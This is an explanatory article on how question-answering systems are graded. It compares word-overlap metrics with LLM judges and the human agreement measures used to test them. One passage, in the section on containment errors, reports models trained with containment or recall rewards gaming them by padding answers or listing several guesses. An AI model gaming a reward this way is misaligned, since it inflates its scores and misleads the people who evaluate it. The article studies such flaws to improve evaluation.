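# How well LLM judges grade question answering when answer style and the number of correct answers vary

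## How answers to questions are graded

Question answering is the task of answering questions asked in ordinary language, such as "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" Researchers compare question answering systems by asking them the same questions and counting the correct answers. People can grade the answers reliably, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an automatic method instead. This may be a formula that compares words, a model trained to match answers, or a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, prompted to act as a judge. Any method has to allow for the many ways a system can phrase a correct answer, and for questions that have several correct answers.

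Each question in a dataset comes with one or more reference answers, also called gold or ground-truth answers, which together form the question's reference set. The candidate answer is the reply of the system under test. A grader takes the question, the reference set and the candidate answer and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made grading itself a research task. They collected answers from five systems and graded them by hand, named the collection EVOUNA, and measured how closely automatic graders reproduced the human verdicts.

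### One question, three graders

One of the questions is "where do the greasers live in the outsiders?", about a gang in S. E. Hinton's novel *The Outsiders*. The only reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". One system, which composes short answers from passages it retrieves, gave exactly those words. Bing Chat gave a longer answer, saying that the story takes place in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and that the greasers live on the poorer East Side of town. GPT-3.5 and an early version of ChatGPT mentioned the East Side but didn't name the city.

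Exact match, the traditional word-overlap rule, accepts a candidate only if it is identical to a reference, ignoring minor differences such as punctuation. It accepts the two-word reply but rejects Bing Chat's. Wang and colleagues used a looser rule for the long answers of LLMs. This rule accepts any candidate that contains a reference, so it accepts both replies. Both rules reject the two answers that mention only the East Side.

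An LLM judge receives the same three items inside a written instruction. In their prompt, Wang and colleagues separate the references with slashes and tell the judge to answer only yes or no on whether the candidate is correct, given the question and the references. Because no string has to match, the judge can accept "Tulsa, in Oklahoma", which the containment rule would reject. Nothing in the procedure prevents it from also accepting "the East Side". The verdict depends on how the model reads the answer, and another model or prompt may produce a different verdict.

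The human grader accepted the short reply and Bing Chat's reply, and rejected the two East Side answers. The annotators followed written rules. For a question about a place, a broad reply such as "Canada" can be enough, but if the answer calls for a city or a state, each of those parts has to be right.

### Answer style

Answer style is everything about a candidate answer that can change while what it asserts in reply to the question stays the same: length, wording, format, order, tone. Here are four versions of one correct answer:

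- Tulsa, Oklahoma
- The greasers live in Tulsa, Oklahoma.
- *The Outsiders* follows two rival groups of teenagers in the 1960s. The greasers are the poorer group. They live in Tulsa, Oklahoma, on the East Side of town.
- I'm not completely sure, but I think they live in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

Exact match accepts only the bare name. The containment rule accepts all four, but it can reject a correct answer that is formatted differently from the reference. Wang and colleagues mention a reference "8 September 2010" and a candidate that gives the date as "September 8, 2010".

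Style and content are sometimes hard to separate. The hedged sentence above still commits to one city, whereas "Tulsa or Oklahoma City" would not. Precision is also part of an answer's content. In *Judging the Judges*, a study of LLM judges on quiz questions, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) told their annotators to reject "December" where the reference is "December 20", and to accept a correct answer with pleasantries added.

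Researchers disagree about how to grade extra information in an answer. Thakur and colleagues accept it if it is correct and does not conflict with the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues grade only the direct answer and ignore errors in the explanation that follows. An answer that names the right city but adds a false remark about a novel would fail under the first set of rules and pass under the second. Long answers contain more such remarks, so a grader's apparent difficulty with length may come partly from the rules used to produce the human labels.

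### Several correct answers

A reference set with five entries can mean different things. In the simplest case, the entries are different names for the same answer, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", and any of them is correct.

Other questions have several distinct correct answers, any one of which is enough. For example, either Henry VIII or Mary I correctly answers "Name a monarch of the House of Tudor". Some of these questions have an unlimited number of correct answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on detecting ambiguous questions, excludes those when scoring response quality because no finite reference set could cover all their answers.

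An example question from Thakur and colleagues instead asks for all five monarchs of the House of Tudor, leaving out Lady Jane Grey. The same five names are now all required, so a candidate answer that gives only four is incomplete. Such lists can be long. Test questions in *QAMPARI* (2022), a benchmark of questions with many answers, have 13.23 answers on average and a median of 7.

In the last case, a question has more than one reading. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so the correct date depends on which event the question means. Many ambiguities are harder to notice. A question about Clay Matthews's career total of sacks (tackles of the quarterback in American football) has two answers, 69.5 and 91.5, because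 two players share the name.

In the first two cases, the entries are alternative references, and any one is enough. In a required list, all of them are necessary. For ambiguous questions, the benchmark's rules determine whether one answer is enough. Min and colleagues ask a system for every plausible answer, along with a rewritten question that fits each one, while an ordinary benchmark with both dates in its reference set would accept either. A plain list of strings doesn't show which rule applies. Five Tudor names separated by slashes look the same whether the question asks for one monarch or all five, so the grader has to work out the rule from the question. Min and colleagues avoid part of this problem by storing a set of sets, with one inner set for each distinct answer that holds the names that count as that answer.

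### Four datasets

Much of the research on graders draws on a few older datasets, and the number of references per question differs widely among them.

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. Its open version keeps only questions with short answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019). *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) reports an average of 1.2 reference answers per question for this version and 13.7 for TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built from 14 trivia and quiz websites. HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), contains about 113,000 questions that mostly require facts from two Wikipedia articles. *QAScore* (2022), which reuses the dataset, describes it as having one correct answer per question.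 AmbigQA takes 14,042 questions from the open version of Natural Questions and provides 2.1 distinct answers per question on average.

These counts measure different things. TriviaQA's many references are mostly aliases. About 93% of its answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and for those Joshi and colleagues accept every alternative name that Wikipedia lists, while numbers and free text get a single reference. Some researchers use only the original answer, so TriviaQA's count depends on the version. According to *What's in a Name?* (2021), a paper on equivalent answers, the extra references in Natural Questions reflect differences between annotators who read the same passage, and these references do not cover all possible answers.

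A dataset with about one reference answer per question can still contain many questions with more than one correct answer. When Min and colleagues had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer, more than half of the development and test questions had at least two. They also report that pairs of the original annotators gave matching answers only 49.2% of the time on the test data, in large part because the questions are ambiguous.

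### How researchers grade the graders

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones on the same candidate answers. Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. It does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake that have opposite effects on a system's score. The strict error rate is the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and the lenient error rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. Balanced error is the average of the two rates, so both count equally however many correct answers the sample contains.

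Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement and subtracts what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each grader assigned verdicts at random while keeping its own overall rate of "correct" verdicts. p_e equals the product of the two graders' rates of "correct" plus the product of their rates of "incorrect". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

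The invented figures below show one grader on two samples of 100 answers. It makes seven mistakes on each.

| | 95 of 100 answers correct | 50 of 100 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 92 | 47 |
| Correct answers rejected | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 1 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 93% |
| Strict error | 3% | 6% |
| Lenient error | 80% | 8% |
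| Balanced error | 42% | 7% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 91.4% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0.86 |

In the first sample, the human marks 95% of answers correct and the grader marks 96% correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.914. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.19. This low value is fair because the grader identified only one of the five wrong answers. A rule that accepted every answer would have higher raw agreement than the grader, at 95%, but a kappa of zero. The overall scores of 96% and 95% also obscure the grader's errors, because the correct answers it rejected nearly offset the wrong answers it accepted.

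Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is one minus the strict error rate. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is a poor measure of leniency. It is higher in the first sample (96%) than in the second (92%), although the lenient error rate is ten times as high in the first.

Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on the proportion of correct answers in the sample. With the error rates in the second column, 6% and 8%, kappa drops from 0.86 to about 0.57 if 95% of answers are correct, though the grader is no worse at telling right from wrong. This makes kappas hard to compare across datasets of different difficulty, and balanced error is safer for that purpose.

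Thakur and colleagues also object that kappa computes chance agreement from each grader's own rate of "correct" verdicts. This partly hides a grader's tendency to be more generous than people, which a test should detect. They prefer Scott's pi, which uses the same formula but computes chance agreement from the two graders' pooled rates. The choice matters little when the rates are close. For example, pi is also 0.19 in the first column above.

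Their own results show that high average raw agreement can hide frequent disagreement on one system's answers. They compared LLM judges with human graders on nine systems' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. One judge, Llama 3 8B, agreed with the human graders on well over 80% of answers on average, with a pi of about 0.6. But it gave the 13B chat version of Llama 2 a score of 82.75%, while the human graders gave it 56.5%. Two graders' scores cannot differ by more than the share of answers on which they disagree, so the judge and the humans must have disagreed on at least a quarter of that system's answers.

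Newer judges show a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models from 2026, and on one benchmark found raw agreement 34 to 41 points above kappa for all of them. The judges chose the better of two responses without a reference answer. The raw agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

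Correlation is an even weaker test. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) point out that a judge that always scores answers too low by the same amount can correlate perfectly with human scores but seldom match them. Of the 54 LLM judges they tested, 36 passed their threshold for correlation. Of those 36, 27 also agreed with human annotators about as closely as, or more closely than, the annotators agreed with each other.

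Agreement between human annotators also varies. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.80 between annotators, who could also award half marks. Wang and colleagues, whose annotators marked answers only as correct or incorrect, found 0.86 to 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.97 or higher on TriviaQA. A judge with a kappa of 0.85 would therefore match the human level on one task and fall well short of it on another.

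### Two standards for the human label

A person grading an answer may judge whether it agrees with the reference or whether it is true. The two judgments usually coincide, but they differ on the greasers question. Two systems answered that the greasers live on the East Side, which is true and which Bing Chat's accepted answer also stated, but they got no credit because the reference answer is a city.

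Wang and colleagues chose to grade answers by whether they agree with the reference, even where the reference is false. They first removed questions whose answers change over time and those whose references had severe faults, such as a lone bracket in place of an answer. This cut their Natural Questions sample from 3,610 questions to 3,020. They kept references that were merely factually wrong. For example, the reference for "was star wars a book or a movie first?" is "film", which they list as an error (the novelisation came out some months before the film). Under their rules, "film" is still correct and "book" is incorrect.

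An LLM judge that accepts "book" therefore makes a lenient error if the standard is agreement with the reference, but no error if the standard is factual correctness. Agreement with the reference takes less work to check because the annotator need not research each question, and it suits a test of whether a grader follows the reference set. Factual correctness is closer to what users of a question answering system care about.

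The difference was small for early systems. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 answers that were marked wrong against their answer key, and found three that were valid but missing from the key and three for which the key was wrong. The share of answers marked wrong because of faults in the key is likely to be larger for stronger systems, since they make fewer real mistakes while the faults in the key remain.

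## Why word-overlap scores change with the wording of an answer

Word-overlap scores compare the text of a candidate answer with the text of a reference answer without accounting for meaning, so two correct answers to the same question can get very different scores. Four common rules are exact match, token F1, containment and edit-distance similarity.

### The scoring rules

Most of these graders first normalise both texts, usually with steps that come from SQuAD, a 2016 reading comprehension dataset. *BOS Summary* (2026) follows these steps and lists them as converting to lowercase, removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces. Exact match then gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

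Normalisation can also cause errors. Deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which no longer matches "s block", and deleting the decimal point makes "3.5" match "35". The steps also have to change with the language. For multilingual questions, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a version that also removes Spanish and Arabic articles and splits Chinese and Japanese text into single characters, so F1 scores in those last two languages can't be compared with the rest.

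Token F1 gives partial credit. The grader splits both texts into tokens (here, words) and counts the ones they share:

precision = shared tokens / tokens in the candidate

recall = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals twice the number of tokens the candidate and reference share, divided by the total number of tokens in both, so every extra word in the candidate lowers its score. The score is 0 if they share no tokens. If a question has several references, the grader scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score.

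Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, give the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The candidate "The country is Sweden" shares one of its four words with the reference. Its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Standard normalisation removes "the", which raises precision to 1/3 and F1 to 0.50. The answer is correct but scores half as much as "Sweden" alone. A correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1) against a one-word reference, or 0.18 for ten words.

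Containment asks only whether the reference appears somewhere in the candidate, so extra words cost nothing.

Edit-distance similarity works on characters instead of words. The usual version is ANLS, short for average normalised Levenshtein similarity:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Small spelling differences lower the score only slightly, and benchmarks usually give no credit to answers that score below a set threshold.

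The table applies all four rules to some invented answers, after normalisation. The reference is "Sweden".

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | Accepts | 1.00 |
| The country is Sweden | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | Accepts | 0.35 |
| Sweeden | Yes, misspelled | 0 | 0.00 | Rejects | 0.86 |
| Not Sweden | No | 0 | 0.67 | Accepts | 0.60 |
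| Norway, Sweden or Denmark | No, three guesses | 0 | 0.40 | Accepts | 0.25 |

When the reference answer is "Sweden", the wrong answer "Not Sweden" has a higher F1 than the correct answer "The country is Sweden", so any F1 threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the wrong one. Some benchmarks use such a threshold. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) counts a response to a question about a past conversation as correct if its F1 is at least 0.5. If articles are removed before scoring, that rule accepts both "Not Sweden" and "The country is Sweden" but rejects "I think the country is Sweden", which scores 0.33.

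Longer references have the same problem. If the reference is "8 September 2010", the correct answer "It was on September 8, 2010" and the wrong answer "8 September 2011" both get an F1 of 0.67.

### Errors of containment

Containment suits the long answers of language models better than exact match does, but it accepts any answer that mentions the reference, even one that rejects it. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models hold to their answers in conversation, gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes if the reference is Edward Hopper. One model in the study gave long answers, so the researchers had an LLM check all of them for such cases.

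The simplest versions of the rule also match parts of words, such as "Mali" inside "Somalia". For this reason, *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses whole-word containment as its main lenient measure and keeps the plain substring version only for comparison with older results.

A candidate answer can even pass by repeating the question. In 208 of the credited cases in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of answers drawn from a structured body of documents, the reference was part of the name of the question's subject. The expected names appeared in the answers 93.1% of the time, while an LLM judge's verdicts implied that the answers stated the intended relation about 90.5% of the time. The study reports this small gap only for one corpus and one matching rule.

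The gap can become large if a model learns from the score. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives a reward for each and gradually shifts towards answers with higher rewards. *R1-Searcher* (2025) tried containment as the reward for a model that answers questions using a search engine, and the model often produced long responses with irrelevant material around the correct answer. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a reward it calls "exact match" led to very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one, so it uses F1 instead. A strict string comparison would not reward length, so the rejected reward was probably a form of containment.

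Token recall has the same weakness because it also ignores extra words. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a model trained with token recall as its reward padded its answers with irrelevant information. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the model listed several possible answers within the limit. They eventually used a language model to assign the reward instead.

Containment also rejects some correct answers because it needs an unbroken match. It can fail when a date is reordered or when a language changes the endings of nouns. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), which sorts the errors of language systems into types, includes Russian answers that correctly named Brazil and Portugal but failed because the sentence required different endings from those in the references. Other answers failed because they spelled a foreign name differently in Cyrillic.

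### Longer answers, lower scores

Chen and colleagues measured how much answer length affects F1 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about a long series of chat sessions. They kept the system fixed (GPT-4o-mini, with the whole conversation in its input) and changed only the prompt that asks for an answer. Average F1 was 18.7% with a prompt from an earlier paper on memory systems, 36.1% with the prompt from the original LoCoMo paper, and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers.

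They attribute the whole 34-point difference to verbosity. This is plausible but not fully established, because they report only F1 for the three prompts, and a new prompt can also change whether an answer is right. An effect this large is still a problem for comparing published results. The ten methods that Chen and colleagues tested on LoCoMo with an LLM judge ranged from 45.0% to 66.5%, a spread of about 22 points. Different prompts alone could produce a larger gap between two teams' F1 scores.

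Answer length can also distort a comparison within one experiment. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) rescored saved answers to 1,540 LoCoMo questions. The Grok model had produced them under two conditions, one with a basic selection of the conversation history and the other with a fuller selection and extra instructions. On the full responses, the second condition scored 2.02 F1 points higher (95% interval 1.47 to 2.50). When only the last line marked "Answer:" was scored, the difference was −0.04 points, with an interval that included zero, so the apparent gain came from the text around the answers.

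The largest of these checks is in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026). They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and passes them to a language model that writes the answer. Their questions were about fictional events, so the models could not answer from memory. They gave four models up to five documents per question and asked for the shortest correct answer. The documents were copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents of different genres. An LLM judge then compared each answer with the reference answer.

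Across 171,228 answers, the judge never rejected one that matched the reference exactly. It also accepted answers that were not exact matches, and these made up another 32.0% of all answers. An exact match was therefore a reliable sign that an answer was correct, but counting only exact matches understated how often the models were correct.

The answers also grew longer as the models received more documents. Exact match and F1 drifted downward in every condition, and exact match fell most for the models whose answers lengthened most. Token recall, which ignores extra words, did not fall. When the documents were of different genres, the judge's scores rose while exact match and F1 fell. The judge's score for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 72.6% with one document to 87.8% with five. A researcher who relied on exact match would have concluded that the extra documents did slight harm.

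The judge is not entirely independent of token recall. Ross and colleagues instructed it, when in doubt, to accept an answer that contains the reference. This makes the judge act somewhat like a containment rule, which may explain part of its agreement with token recall. The instruction is unlikely to explain all of the 32.0%, because many wordings that a person would accept are neither exact matches nor doubtful.

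### Short answers to questions about images

Requiring short answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about a picture, chart or scanned page. They told the models to reply with a single word or phrase. One model read the name on an aircraft as "Air France", and the benchmark marked it wrong because the reference answer was "Airfrance".

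The researchers collected about 37,000 answers that the official scoring rules of six benchmarks had rejected. An LLM judge then compared each answer with the references, without seeing the image. Human reviewers also checked a sample of 570 answers and accepted 97.6% of those the judge had accepted. A second judge model agreed with the first on 89.5% of the answers, and its results showed nearly the same pattern across benchmarks.

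Of the answers that the official scoring marked wrong, the share that were acceptable varied by dataset and answer type. For the four open-weight models, it was 28% to 48% on ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, and 0% to 4% on ChartQA's machine-written questions, whose answers are mostly numbers or other simple values. The share was highest for answers made of several parts (39%), followed by text copied from the image (36%), and was 21% for numbers, dates and yes/no answers.

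These false errors made up a larger share of all errors for stronger models. On ST-VQA, the official scores of the four open-weight models ranged from 70.2% to 84.3%, and the share of their errors that the judge found acceptable rose in the same order, from 28.5% to 47.7%. GPT-5.4 made only nine official errors in a sample of 200 questions about documents, and the judge accepted seven of them. This fits the pattern, although the sample is tiny.

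Ye and colleagues also reworded the prompts and changed their formatting without changing the task. For one model, Gemma 3, a rewrite changed the official verdict on an average of 29.4% of questions about infographics and 3.1% of the machine-written chart questions. Some verdicts changed because the reworded prompt led the model to give a different answer, not just to word the same answer differently.

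They then tried to repair the scoring with fixed rules. Stripping phrases such as "The answer is" from the candidates raised official accuracy by 0.26 percentage points, accepting more written forms of each reference raised it by 1.06 points, and doing both raised it by 1.34 points. So narrow references lowered scores more than wordy answers did. The combined repair recovered only 17% of the rejected answers that the judge had found acceptable. Recognizing most of the rest requires knowledge of paraphrases or alternative names. The study audited only rejected answers, so it measures how much wrongful rejections lower official scores, but not how many wrong answers the scoring accepts.

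### What early studies found

Researchers noticed the problem before chatbots made long answers common. In *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR*, Möller, Risch and Pietsch (2021) built a German dataset whose answers are spans of text marked in a passage. They reported that F1, and especially exact match, penalised differences in style, such as "Lion" against "in star constellation Lion". When they checked mismatches by hand, they often found the model's answer as good as the reference or better.

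They instead counted an answer as correct if it overlapped the reference at any position in the passage. On "what" questions, their model scored 42.4% by exact match, 68.3% by F1 and 80.1% by this overlap rule. The rule works only for systems that select text from a passage, and it would accept a span that shares a single unimportant word with the reference.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) did the most to document the failure of exact match, in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They took 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers marked each answer as correct or incorrect without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer, and they could search the web for evidence. A third annotator settled their 202 disagreements.

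Ten of the systems retrieved passages before answering. The other two answered without retrieving any. Both were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. One version received only the question, and the other also received 64 example questions with short answers.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
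| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| DPR (copies its answer from a passage) | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² (writes its answer from passages) | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% |

The two versions of InstructGPT differ by 21 points on exact match but by 4 points in the human verdicts, so the examples mostly changed the form of the answers. Both versions ranked below all ten retrieval systems on exact match, whereas the human graders ranked the version with examples first. The exact-match ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.23 with the human ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation for F1 was slightly higher, at 0.37.

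Kamalloo and colleagues found that 50.3% of the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected meant the same as a reference answer but used different words. These include different forms of a name ("B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar"), answers with an added or missing detail ("ordinary citizens" for "citizens") and full sentences that contain the reference. Such sentences made up 10.1% of the 493 answers, so a rule that accepts any answer containing the reference would have fixed only a minority of the failures.

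The rest had more to do with the questions and references than with style. Another 20.6% came from questions whose references listed only some of the possible answers. For example, one question asked for an example of a government monopoly, but its references left out the US Postal Service. Differences in precision, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960", made up 15.0%. About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. Adding other names for each reference would therefore help with only part of the problem.

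The human scores in this study measure whether an answer is true, not whether it agrees with the reference, so they are higher than they would be under the stricter standard of Wang and colleagues. Some of the 59-point gap for InstructGPT without examples comes from incomplete or wrong references. But the study used the same questions and references for every system, and the gap for DPR was only 13 points. Most of the difference between the two gaps must come from the form of the answers, although systems that copy from passages may also be more likely to give the particular answer the annotators recorded.

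Scores were closer to human judgments when the references were written as patterns. In a second test, the researchers used 444 older questions whose references are regular expressions, which can allow for several spellings or word orders. Human graders' scores were still higher than the pattern-matching scores, by 9.9 points on average, compared with about 24 points for exact match on the first set. Both methods also ranked the systems in the same order, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT. However, someone has to write a good pattern for each question.

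### The case for overlap scores

One advantage of overlap scores is that they take very little computation, so a researcher can rescore every answer after a change. Ye and colleagues ran their repaired scoring on 166,731 answers in about 45 seconds without a graphics processor. Another advantage is that the same answers always get the same scores, whereas an LLM judge's scores may change when its provider updates the model.

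Lexical rules make few lenient errors on ordinary answers. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) compared several graders with the majority verdict of three human annotators. In 7,500 evaluations, containment, which the paper labels "exact match", accepted only 11 answers that the human majority had rejected. But it was much too strict, and its kappa with the human verdicts was between 0.37 and 0.61 on three of the datasets, where every LLM judge tested scored above 0.7. On Wang and colleagues' EVOUNA answers, too, lexical rules err mostly by being too strict.

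More flexible measures are not always better. Badshah and Sajjad also tested BERTScore, which compares a language model's numerical representations of words and can therefore match synonyms. With a cut-off of 0.5, it agreed with people less well than containment did in 12 of 16 combinations of system and dataset, because it accepted many wrong answers. *Not One Belief* kept containment as its main score after its LLM judge missed a validation standard set in advance.

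For the *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains*, Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues (2026) kept string matching and controlled the format of the answers. They avoided LLM judges because the cost would exclude some research groups and because a judge's errors bias the scores unless researchers measure and correct for them. They wrote questions with exact, unambiguous answers and stored a few variants where necessary, such as "green" and "lime green".

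Their instructions require a system to write dates as year-month-day, abbreviate units, leave out thousands separators, list multiple answers in order of appearance and put the result after a fixed label. The scoring program extracts the text after the label and first checks whether dates, version numbers or quantities with units match exactly. If that check fails, it accepts an answer whose edit similarity to any stored variant is above 0.9.

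This threshold is strict for short answers. One wrong character in a ten-character answer gives a similarity of exactly 0.9, so "Air France" would still fail against "Airfrance". In longer answers, the rule can miss a difference that matters. "Apollo 12 lunar module" has a similarity of 0.95 to "Apollo 11 lunar module" and would pass.

A system that leaves out the label gets no credit, even if its answer is right. Llabrés and colleagues defend this as realistic because many applications need output in a fixed form. The accuracy figures, which reached 60% for the winning entry, therefore reflect both how well a system reads documents and how well it follows formatting instructions. Format rules are also hard to add to older datasets. Ross and colleagues asked for the shortest correct answer, and almost a third of their models' answers were still correct without matching the reference. The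 competition could rely on string matching because its organisers chose the questions, references and format together.

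## LLM judges on short and long answers

An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase or a reordered date, so the wording of a correct answer should affect its grades less than it affects a formula's scores. How much wording still matters depends on the judge. In the 2023 EVOUNA experiment, the judge was almost as reliable as a person on answers of a few words but far less reliable on answers of a few sentences. Newer judges agree with people more closely on full responses, but few studies measure whether their errors still depend on length.

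### What a judge prompt contains

A judge prompt contains the question, the references, the candidate answer and an instruction on what counts as correct and what form the verdict should take. Wang and colleagues wrote a one-sentence instruction that doesn't define "correct". Later prompts are more specific. In *AMA-Bench*, a benchmark of questions about logs of AI agents at work, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to consider completeness, relevance and factual correctness compared with the reference. The prompt in *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, lists grounds for rejection: contradicting the reference, omitting required information, introducing a substantive error or failing to answer.

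Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, add six worked examples and the passage that the question is about to the judge's prompt. Han and colleagues use two prompts that present the reference and candidate answers in opposite orders, because a judge's verdict can depend on which comes first. The judge awards no, partial or full credit under each prompt, and they average the two scores.

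Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, sets out unusually explicit rules on style. The benchmark has 1,071 questions about long PDF documents and revises an older one, whose scoring rejected "1358000" if the reference was "1,358,000". The judge now reads the system's whole response and applies these rules:

| Feature of the candidate answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Different wording, capitals, units or separators | Ignore |
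| Text around the answer | Ignore |
| List in a different order | Ignore |
| Different value | Reject |
| List with missing or extra items | Reject |
| Several guesses that include the reference | Reject |
| Declining to answer | Accept only if the reference is "Not answerable" |
| Declining, then offering the nearest figure | Reject |

Under these rules, "Norway, Sweden or Denmark" fails when the reference is "Sweden", although it passes a containment check. Adding true details does not lower the grade. The rules do not cover false remarks in the surrounding text, which a judge following the *SciEGQA* prompt might treat as substantive errors. Neither Zhang's rules nor the prompts of Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mention hedging, so the judge has to decide whether "I think it's Tulsa" commits to an answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) examines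 how such phrases affect judges, partly with EVOUNA answers.

Zhang's judge is not given the document and must treat the reference answer as correct. A judge that is given the document can fail to read a scanned page and then wrongly mark the system's answer as fabricated. But Zhang's judge repeats any mistake in the reference, so Zhang first corrected 106 of the original 1,082 annotations. Most of these errors were found because a system had answered confidently and scored zero.

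One problem was that the references were inconsistent about how to express an absence. Of the questions beginning "how many", 14 had the reference "0" for something that was absent, and 56 had "Not answerable", some for nearly identical questions. A system that wrote "there are none" was right on the first group and wrong on the second, while a system that declined to answer had the opposite result. Zhang reviewed all 208 unanswerable questions and changed 14 references to accept both replies, but only where the page or chart named in the question exists and the thing asked about is verifiably missing from it.

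### The EVOUNA experiment

In the spring of 2023, Wang and colleagues collected answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. Each of the 24,790 answers has a human label. FiD, an older system that reads 100 retrieved passages, averaged 4.8 tokens per answer. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered without retrieval and averaged 31 to 42 tokens. Bing Chat, which searches the web, averaged about 50. The judge was GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), which was also one of the systems under test.

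The table gives the results on Natural Questions. Lexical matching means exact match for FiD and containment for the other systems. A second person labelled 500 answers from each system as a benchmark for the automatic graders.

| System | Judge agrees with human label | Lexical matching agrees | Second person agrees | Score from human labels | Score from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 93.6% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.9% | 67.3% |
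| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 96.8% | 65.5% | 58.8% |
| ChatGPT | 82.2% | 80.3% | 95.6% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 82.5% | 96.6% | 78.8% | 66.2% |
| Bing Chat | 69.5% | 82.3% | 95.5% | 79.9% | 54.1% |

The judge came close to the second person on FiD's answers and fell 26 points short on Bing Chat's. People ranked Bing Chat first of the five systems, and the judge ranked it last. Lexical matching also ranked it first. (The paper prints another set of human scores elsewhere, but only the ones above fit its precision and recall figures.)

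The pattern on TriviaQA was similar but weaker. The judge agreed with the human label on 95.7% of FiD's answers, 91% to 93% of the answers from the three systems without retrieval, and 80.9% of Bing Chat's. Lexical matching agreed with the human label on 89.8% of Bing Chat's answers. People marked 89.6% of Bing Chat's answers correct, just below GPT-4's 90.2%, while the judge marked 72.8% correct and ranked Bing Chat fourth. TriviaQA is probably easier for any method to grade because it lists many aliases for its answers.

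### Whether style explains the gap

The five systems differ in accuracy as well as style. Bing Chat answered more questions correctly than FiD, and a judge that mostly errs by rejecting correct answers will make more mistakes on a more accurate system even if style has no effect. The precision and recall figures make it possible to check this because, combined with the human scores, they give the rates at which the judge rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones.

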